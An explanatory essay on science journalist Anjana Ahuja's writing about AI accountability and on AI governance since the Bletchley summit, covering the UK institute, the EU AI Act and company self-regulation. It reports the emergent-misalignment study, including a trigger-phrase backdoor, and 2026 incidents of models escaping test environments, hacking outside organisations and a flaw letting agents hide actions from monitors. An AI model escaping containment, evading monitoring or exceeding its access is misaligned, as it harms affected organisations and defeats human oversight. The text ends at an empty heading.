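# Anjana Ahuja on AI regulation and governance: the Bletchley summit and beyond

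## Anjana Ahuja and the events behind the debate

Anjana Ahuja is a British science journalist who writes a column for the *Financial Times*. She regularly covers artificial intelligence, including the question of who should hold the companies that build it to account. Governments began to treat that question as urgent in 2023, when the United Kingdom invited ministers and technology executives to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London, for the first international summit on AI safety. Since then, the European Union has put duties on AI developers into law, while the UK relies on a public institute that tests models with the developers' cooperation. Developers themselves still write many of the safety rules they follow day to day.

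### A physicist turned columnist

Ahuja came to journalism from research. According to *Anjana Ahuja*, a profile by Speakers for Schools, a charity that arranges talks in British schools, she went to a comprehensive school in Essex and studied physics at Imperial College London. She then did a PhD in space physics, using data on the Sun's magnetic field from the Ulysses probe. She finished in 1994 and joined *The Times* as a graduate trainee, later becoming a feature writer with a weekly science column. Penguin Random House's author note, *Anjana Ahuja*, also mentions this post.

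Ahuja writes a weekly *Financial Times* column on science, technology and global health, according to *Anjana Ahuja*, a biography from the European influenza research group ESWI. The biography also describes her as one of the first journalists to cover the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, in early January 2020. She later wrote *Spike*, a book about the pandemic, with Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research. She is a trustee of Sense About Science, a small charity that presses for the use of evidence in policymaking.

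Ahuja also writes about vaccines, genetics and climate, and she tries not to write about AI three weeks in a row, she said in an interview with an Oxford student newspaper, The Oxford Blue's *In conversation Anjana Ahuja on three decades of science journalism*. The AI-related column she mentioned was mainly about education. Harvard had started a course built on unsolved problems, and she wondered how to train scientists once machines can retrieve so much of what is already known. She also described changing her mind about regulation in another field. Years ago she opposed a sugar tax on libertarian grounds, but now she would probably support one, because she has come to think that many people lack the money, time or access to fresh food they need to choose well. Her view on food policy is weak evidence of her position on AI law.

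Ahuja's writing on AI is harder to find than her biography, because the *Financial Times* sells its journalism by subscription and few if any of her AI columns are free to read in full. Readers without a subscription depend on the occasional licensed reprint in another newspaper and on other writers who quote or summarise her. A summary may keep her conclusion but drop the qualifications, and a handful of pieces cannot show how her thinking changed from year to year. No column of hers on the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI law or the UK institute turns up in the freely available material. She may have written about them, but that material gives no basis for attributing to her an opinion on any of the three.

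### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister who called the summit, explained his approach a week beforehand at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. These organisations, he said, did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and were racing one another to build the best ones. He argued that governments should therefore not rely on companies "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

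Sunak said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He cited a standing presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead build its own capacity to evaluate AI models. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce for this purpose, and Sunak announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would follow.

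This fitted the UK's existing policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, says ministers had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy by 2022. Existing regulators would lightly govern how people used AI, and the government would not regulate the underlying technology.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the number of participants at about 150, from governments, industry, universities and civil society. US Vice President Kamala Harris attended, as did Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. China also sent representatives, which some people in Britain had opposed. Sunak replied in his closing address, published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that a serious strategy had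 to begin with all the leading AI powers.

On the first day, the participating governments issued a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, signed it along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It also covers some narrow systems with similarly dangerous abilities.

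The signatory governments distinguished the risk that people deliberately misuse a model from the risk that its developers lose control of it because it doesn't behave as humans intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most significant capabilities could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also named more familiar problems, including bias, privacy and deceptive content.

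In the Declaration's key passage on accountability, the governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluation and other suitable measures. The governments also encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The Declaration creates no duty that a court could enforce and no body to check compliance, and it leaves each country free to choose policies that suit its own circumstances and laws. In *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) reported for *Time* that officials at Bletchley did not try to agree on enforceable limits.

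On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that public bodies should take part in testing the next generation of models before release, and the companies committed to supporting independent evaluation. Perrigo pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised the UK early or priority access in June, and that Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added. Sunak also did not say whether governments would receive a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it works, or could only send it queries from outside.

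Governments at the summit also backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Participants discussed other ideas but did not adopt them. According to the summit chair's summary, several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Some suggested reversing the burden of proof, so that a developer would have to show that a model was safe before deploying it. Others wanted governments to start testing models much earlier, during training.

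The United States had meanwhile gone further in its formal requirements. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government when they were training potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests. Harris announced an American safety institute in a speech in London. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

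### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

The British government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, as Infosecurity Magazine recounts, and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, the last day of the summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and its research team formed the core of the new body. The science ministry kept the taskforce's other job of finding uses for AI in public services.

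Ministers set out the institute's purpose in a founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The evaluations were to begin with four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological or chemical weapon, or run a large disinformation campaign.
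- **Societal impacts:** effects such as manipulation, biased outputs, psychological harm and damage to trust in institutions.
- **System safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards hold up against people determined to break them, and whether its weights are secure.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when humans try to intervene.

The same paper says the institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Its evaluations would systematically assess a model's properties, without setting a pass mark or conditions for deployment. The work also depended on access that companies had agreed to give. A developer could therefore receive a worrying result from the institute and still legally release the model, unless some other law prohibited it.

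The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute but changed its name and narrowed its remit. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that security had been the focus from the start. But the founding list of things to evaluate had included biased outputs, so more than the name changed.

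Cyber capabilities are now a visible part of the AI Security Institute's published work. In spring 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Around the same time, its researchers examined whether AI models would sabotage safety research and how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the person asking.

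Ministers use these results. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) cited the institute's measurements of how long a cyber task the leading models can dependably finish. From late 2024 onwards, that length had been doubling every five months. The most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend. Narayan was reporting on a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself had disclosed such incidents.

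In October 2026 the government announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The plans include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in mid-November, in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models and relied on the goodwill of the leading developers.

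### Self-regulation and statutory oversight

Self-regulation means that AI companies write and enforce their own safety rules. For example, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published safety policies the week before the Bletchley summit. Participants at the summit discussed the policies and pushed developers to publish more. But each company had chosen what to promise and could revise its promises later.

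Under statutory oversight, a public body uses powers set in law to supervise companies. The UK institute is a public body but lacks such powers, so it does not qualify. The European Commission has them, and its AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

The Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Under Article 53 its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model, and must give other businesses the information they need to build products on it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of free, open-source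 models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Under Article 55 the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

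Much of the testing under the Act therefore still happens inside the companies, and a provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. But the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

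## What Ahuja has argued about AI and accountability

Ahuja was asking who should be accountable for AI almost nine years before the Bletchley summit. Her clearest statement is an article she wrote for the *Financial Times* in early 2015, when she contributed regularly to the paper. The full text is free to read in Gulf News as *When a moral machine is better than a flawed human being*. Few of her later AI columns are free to read, so any account of her recommendations has to rely heavily on this one.

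Ahuja was writing about vehicles and robots. She opened with the X-47B, an unmanned aircraft that Northrop Grumman was about to test on a US warship, and compared it with Google's driverless car. She was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, among others. Ahuja took the letter as a warning that AI was advancing faster than people had thought through its potential for good and ill. She called the letter timely because the technology was outpacing society's ability to deal with it.

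### The 2015 demand

Ahuja started with liability. She wrote that nobody could say who would be liable if a driverless car crashed, although four US states already allowed testing on public roads and the UK was likely to follow that year. She wanted the law to be clear so that consumers would have confidence in the cars.

She then turned to a car that can avoid a potentially fatal collision only by mounting the pavement, and asked whether it should be programmed to hit an adult rather than a child. This is a version of the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. It was still on the policy agenda three years later, when Renda (2018) examined it in *Ethics, algorithms and self-driving cars* for the Brussels think tank CEPS. Ahuja argued that society, "rather than Silicon Valley investors", should dictate how quickly such questions get answers.

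Ahuja was writing about the pace at which people settle the ethical questions, which is narrower than a call for public control over the pace of AI development. But the two are connected, because if a company cannot sell a car until the public has agreed how it should behave in an emergency, the public also controls the launch date. Ahuja did not say whether "society" meant a parliament, a regulator or the courts, which would produce very different rules.

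Ahuja's strongest language comes near the end of the Gulf News text. Five universities, including Tufts and Yale, were studying whether robots could learn right from wrong, and she complained that this research was going on in a "regulatory vacuum". She mentioned that Ryan Calo, an American law professor, had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to oversee developments. She demanded some means of holding researchers to account, noting that many work in "rich, private corporations".

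The demand is Ahuja's own, but the commission was Calo's proposal, and she did not say that Congress should create it. Mentioning it straight after the "vacuum" does suggest some sympathy. It would also have been a weaker body than her summary implies. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), Calo proposed a centre of expertise that would advise lawmakers, agencies and courts about robotics, and he said that it would not make rules for the technology, at least at first. Its advice might have helped with unclear liability law, but it would not have given anyone power over a private company that did not want to explain itself.

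### The robot that could not choose

To show why a machine might need something like morality, Ahuja described an experiment conducted the year before at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Researchers there programmed a robot to stop a person, played by a second robot, from falling down a hole. It did this reliably, but when two "people" headed for the hole at once, it sometimes hesitated for so long that it saved neither. Alan Winfield, who led the work, reported that both fell in 14 of 33 trials. Ahuja wrote that a robot programmed to save one life is surely better than a perplexed robot that saves none.

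Ahuja is right about the outcome, but the experiment is weak support for artificial morality as the remedy. The robot had a goal but no good way to stick to a choice between two equal claims on it. An engineer could fix that with a crude rule, such as "go to the nearest person and don't switch", without making the robot reason about right and wrong. But somebody would have to decide whether the nearest person comes first, or the youngest, or the one most likely to survive. The Bristol robot better illustrates the question Ahuja had asked a few paragraphs earlier, about whose morals should go into the machines, than the one she used it for.

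### Would more automation be more humane?

Ahuja ended the article by arguing that any scrutiny of AI should also challenge the assumption that human agency is superior. Google's software might not instinctively avoid a pedestrian, she wrote, but it would not fall asleep at the wheel. A robot soldier with a moral code and no emotions would never shoot out of fear, anger or panic. A more automated world might therefore be "a more humane one".

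This could look like an argument against the oversight she had just asked for, since there seems less reason to burden the makers of machines that behave better than people. One version of this objection is serious. If a driverless car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a rule that keeps it off the road for another two years leads to deaths the car would have prevented, and those deaths are much less visible than a crash involving a robot. Ahuja's closing claim implies that regulators should compare a machine with the humans it would replace rather than with a perfect driver.

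But somebody has to make the comparison, and the company that built the car holds most of the data. The first pedestrian death in a self-driving crash shows the difficulty. In March 2018, a test car Uber was operating in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability*, a University of Texas teaching case, uses her death to examine who is accountable when an AI system makes a fatal mistake.

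The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The human safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver therefore failed in the way Ahuja said humans fail, but the software also failed, without being tired or distracted. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

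Without the NTSB, outsiders would have known little about what the software did. The board's record in aviation also suggests that scrutiny can help make automated systems safe. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the lessons the board draws from each crash are one reason flying has become so much safer, and nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash in 2017. Engines, pilot training and many other things also improved over the decades, so the board deserves only some of the credit. Still, airlines would probably have learned less by investigating themselves in private.

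Another problem with "humane" is that it depends on the designer's aims. In *How Driverless Cars Think* (2018), a reply published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, two Carnegie Mellon philosophers pointed out that a developer has to decide which values take priority in a car's design, and that no choice is uniquely right. They wanted public debate about those values and about what developers should have to disclose. A car that brakes for everything and a car that keeps traffic flowing might both beat the average driver, but on different measures.

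The robot soldier is her weakest example. A machine cannot panic, but it also cannot feel pity, refuse an order out of disgust or be tried by a court martial. If it shoots the wrong person, responsibility has to fall on a commander, a programmer or a manufacturer, each of whom can blame the other two, and that makes accountability more urgent. The ending of the Gulf News piece gives a reason to judge machines fairly, which takes the sort of outside access she had asked for, so it does not undo her case for scrutiny.

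### The beliefs of the people in charge

In her *Financial Times* column of 10 May 2023, *We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries*, Ahuja discussed TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for seven overlapping schools of thought. They range from transhumanism, whose followers hope to improve the human body and mind through technology, to longtermism, whose followers give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that people in these movements use visions of utopia and apocalypse to justify reckless projects, and that this distracts attention from present harms such as biased algorithms.

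Writers on the subject often cite Ahuja's column, usually alongside several others, for the claim that figures such as Musk and the investor Peter Thiel sympathise with these ideas. The citations don't show how much of the theory she accepted or what she wanted anyone to do about it. The headline contains a recommendation of sorts, but editors commonly write newspaper headlines.

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a critical essay in *Asterisk*, names the *Financial Times* among the publications that had endorsed the concept, probably a reference to Ahuja's column. *Asterisk* has ties to effective altruism, one of the seven movements, so it is not neutral. But the essay makes a good objection, which is that Gebru and Torres bundle Eliezer Yudkowsky with Marc Andreessen even though the two agree on very little. Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable AI safely, while Andreessen,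 a venture capitalist, wants development to go faster.

This matters quite a lot for accountability. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the most advanced AI work and Andreessen wants them not to interfere, so knowing that both belong to the same intellectual family gives a legislator almost no help in deciding which rules to write. It may be more useful to know what a founder's company stands to gain. Still, a few people are making choices about AI on behalf of everybody else, and it seems reasonable for a journalist to ask what they believe. In that respect, the 2023 headline follows naturally from her remark about Silicon Valley investors.

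It is harder to reconcile with her praise for the open letter. The Future of Life Institute belongs to the circle of people worried about extinction whom Gebru and Torres criticise. Ahuja may have become more suspicious of that circle between 2015 and 2023, or she may think that a warning can be sound even when the people giving it have odd philosophical commitments. The freely available material does not show which.

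### Companies that build what they fear

Ahuja (2024) returned to the companies' motives that November in *Should we be fretting over AI's feelings?*, a column reprinted in Singapore's *Straits Times*. People usually discuss humanlike AI as a danger to humans, Ahuja wrote, but philosophers and AI researchers had begun to ask whether the machines themselves might one day be bored or harmed. Anthropic had appointed an "AI welfare" researcher that September. An international group of researchers had just said in a report that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious, or capable of acting as agents in a strong sense, in the near future, and would therefore matter morally.

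All of that is reporting, but Ahuja gives her own judgement in a passage from the Financial Times version. She wrote that worrying about AI's feelings seems outlandish but exposes the paradox that companies are racing to make AI more intelligent and more humanlike while also worrying that it will become too intelligent and too humanlike.

Despite the apparent paradox, a company can consistently worry about the technology and race to build it if it believes that its rivals will build it anyway and that it would handle the risks better than they would. That isn't very reassuring, and it implies that no company can reasonably stop alone, which is a standard reason for wanting rules that bind all of them at once. In the freely available passages, Ahuja doesn't make this argument or call for any policy. Nor does she say whether she thinks a company should assess the moral status of its own product,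 as Anthropic's new researcher was doing.

### Models that turn malicious

In September 2025, Ahuja wrote about emergent misalignment in her column *How AI models can optimise for malice*. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a model after further training on a narrow flawed task. The finding raises the accountability problem in a more practical form.

The research came from Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, who published *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a security hole that nobody mentioned. The researchers then asked the retrained model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI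 should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions. The retrained model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how such a model would behave in general use.

The team also trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but this time the user openly asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the problem. A plausible explanation is that the first model had learned to act like someone who deceives people who trust them, and carried that character into other conversations. In a version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

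Qureshi, introducing an interview with Evans, lists some of the stranger results. Models recommended stealing cargo from ships, added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party, and wrote a story about going back in time to kill Einstein in his crib. Evans was concerned about scale, saying that if a billion people use ChatGPT each month and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of really misaligned behaviour, a lot of people will be affected. That would be about a million people a month if the chance applies once to each person. In *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, an expert reaction from New Zealand's Science Media Centre, the computer scientist Andrew Lensen called the work further evidence that language models can behave in unpredictable or dangerous ways.

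The finding complicates the hopeful ending of Ahuja's 2015 article, where she expected a machine without emotions to be free of the cruelty that comes from anger or fear. A retrained GPT-4o presumably feels no anger, but it still produced malicious answers because it had learned patterns from examples.

It also complicates liability. A business that buys access to a model and trains it on its own sloppy data could unintentionally produce a harmful system, and it is unclear whether the business or the developer that sold a model with this weakness would be responsible. Testing the model before sale might not help, because the original passed. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and an inspector who did not know the phrase could easily miss the problem. An inspector would do better with access to the training data, which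 outsiders rarely have.

It is unclear whether Ahuja drew any of these conclusions. No licensed reprint of the 2025 column has turned up, and its title and subject do not show whether she called for a particular policy.

### What recurs

No AI column of hers from 2026 has turned up in reprint either. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a *Financial Times* piece carried by The Irish Times, might be mistaken for one, but it appears to be by Martin Wolf, the *Financial Times*' chief economics commentator. Its proposal for an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China should not be attributed to Ahuja.

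In articles from 2015, 2023 and 2024, Ahuja complained that a small group of private companies and wealthy individuals make choices about AI that affect everyone else. The record is too thin to show that she repeatedly recommended any particular remedy. She explicitly asked for legal clarity on liability, public control over how fast the ethical questions are settled, and some means of holding researchers to account, all in the 2015 article.

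Many people who disagree about regulation could support those requests, because Ahuja's 2015 article does not say who should hold companies to account, what they should be able to demand from a company, or what should happen if it refuses. Other commentators have been more specific. Ramos (2026), in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, also argues that democracies cannot leave the defence of their values to private companies, and adds that governments have real influence over how companies deploy AI because they control access to their markets.

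## Company promises, public testing or law

Since Bletchley, proposals for holding AI developers to account have usually relied on the companies themselves, a public institute that tests their models, or a regulator with legal powers. Few people want only one of these. The main disagreement is about which should have final authority.

### The case for each

According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. In a joint paper, they argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete. Eighteen months earlier, France had itself proposed including those models in the Act. Since then, a French start-up, Mistral, had begun building them, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, had warned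 that high compliance costs could kill it.

Developers' knowledge of the technology is a better argument for company promises than industrial policy is. Developers watch a model throughout its training, see its failures first and can change a safeguard within days. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published guidelines for itself, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can continue. OpenAI expects to revise them as it learns more, and no parliament could rewrite a statute that often.

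In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes how one company's good practice spreads to others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own observation, and the method can only spread practices that job candidates can see and care about. Amodei does not think it is enough, and he calls for legislation in the same essay.

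Sunak argued that testing should come first because ministers could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Under the AI Safety Institute's founding paper, the UK government would first learn what advanced systems could do, then use the findings to inform its regulatory framework. A law passed in 2023 might have required tests that were useless a year later, and officials without their own scientists could not have judged the results. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes such institutes as a bridge between scientific assessment and policy, and counts seven more that other countries had set up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, adds that an American government would find cooperation confined to the security of the most advanced models easier to accept than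 broad regulation.

In December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, gave a different reason for not legislating. He said that a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive, because Britain might lose access to the best ones (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Unlike Sunak's objection, which weakens as the institute learns more, Reynolds's would apply until other countries passed similar laws.

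Six months after Bletchley, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued for legal powers in *Safety first?* (2024). It compared AI with medicines, where companies help to shape the standards but a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. It proposed powers to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to block releases that looked too unsafe. The institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that industry might have to pay through fees or levies.

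In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, addressed to the government of Andy Burnham, now Prime Minister, Ritchie adds that regulating models can be more efficient than regulating the businesses that use them. If the state wants models to resist users who try to talk them out of their safeguards, it can ask a handful of developers once instead of asking thousands of businesses that mostly can't fix the models. Ritchie compares this with cars, which have rules both for driving and for seatbelts. Some risks, such as a model evading human control, have no user to regulate.

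### Can companies be trusted to stop?

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, each time after an incident. In July two of its models escaped from a closed test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find material that would help them complete the test. On 18 August OpenAI paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause both to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's safety framework. Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

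OpenAI's response is a point in favour of self-regulation. The company had set a danger level in advance, saw signs that a model was reaching it, and slowed down without a regulator telling it to.

The September pause is less reassuring. On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but an automatic stop failed and a person ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

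OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. Earlier in the year, it had let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carry out a pilot review of some of its systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, which a public inspector with a right to return could do.

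OpenAI was also slow to tell at least one of the organisations affected. In June one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September, TechSpot reports. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that is willing to halt its own training can still fail to tell others promptly that they have been affected.

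Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. TechSpot notes that Anthropic's agents had hacked three outside organisations, but Amodei says that no security incident prompted his company's slowdown. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

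So companies can stop for weeks, even in a race. It is much less clear whether one would stop for a year, or shelve a finished product that a rival was about to match, and nothing in 2026 tested this.

Amodei seems to agree that goodwill alone is not enough. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Amodei wants a law that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves without human guidance, and the pace of frontier development as a whole. He still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

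Amodei's call for regulation carries some weight because he heads a company known for voluntary restraint. He also has an interest, since complying with rules modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic less than it would cost its competitors. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside the company. Amodei's interest is a good reason to let somebody else draft the law, but it is not evidence that voluntary pauses are enough.

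Ahuja's 2015 complaint about researchers in "rich, private corporations" is closer to Amodei's request for outside checks than to Altman's promise to act alone, though she has no known view on either.

### Does testing work without legal powers?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that governments had held no such conversation when the internet was young, and that people now suffer cyberattacks as a result. He conceded that the agreements contained little detail and that the event was more a conference than a summit. But he argued that the alternative was no meeting at all, and that this one had created a group of policymakers who would meet again in Korea and France.

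The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, is much harsher. It calls the Declaration a jumble of "commonplace platitudes" that added no new mechanism and made no advance on a UNESCO recommendation adopted by 193 countries in 2021. It is more hopeful about the agreement on testing, but says success will depend on putting it into operation quickly and securing genuine cooperation from the companies.

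The meetings Martin valued went well at first. In Seoul in May 2024, scientists presented an interim report on AI risks and more companies brought safety frameworks. Then France shifted the focus of the next summit, in February 2025, towards investment. Organisations that wanted to discuss security threats had to hold their sessions in hotels around Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes, and the US Vice President, JD Vance, announced that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The forum Martin valued had lasted about fifteen months. The institute survived, so its record is better evidence of whether the Bletchley summit achieved anything.

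By May 2024, three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it had asked for, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Evaluators who did get access could usually send a model questions but not see its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute also questioned the tests themselves, because a developer can train a model on the questions it will face or change the model after testing. The experiments on emergent misalignment later showed that a small amount of further training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Laboratory tests also reveal little about an app that someone else builds on the model.

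The complaint about access looks dated now. The AI Security Institute says it regularly tests leading systems before their public release, and in 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. Even if a government cannot block a release, it can use such findings to warn banks and hospitals to repair their systems.

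The complaint about power still applies, and Mythos is the clearest example. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and chose which businesses would get early access to prepare their defences. Ritchie points out that the institute could study the model, but the British government had no formal say in the plan. Anthropic's decision may well have been right. If it had been reckless, the institute could have told ministers, but they could have done little except complain.

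Ritchie also objects that the institute's evaluation of Mythos emphasised the model's increased capabilities as much as its risks. This is less convincing, because most of the risk from a model that is good at hacking lies in that capability. His worry about incentives is more convincing. A company gets a useful free service from the institute as long as the results are reassuring. Once the institute tells it about a serious new danger, the company may be liable for negligence if it carries on, so it could decide it would rather not know.

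Officials fear that a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American models, Constantin writes, citing The Guardian. A company might well be less candid with testers who could pass its secrets to an enforcer. Ritchie proposes keeping the regulator separate from the institute and strictly limiting what they share, as the UK already does in financial services. That would protect candour, but the regulator would lack some of the best evidence, so it would need its own inspection powers and technical staff.

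A voluntary approach does not guarantee access either. The US government at one point blocked non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release. Britain had no recourse, even though it had passed no law that could have caused offence. Ahuja has no known view on Bletchley or the institute.

### Can law keep up?

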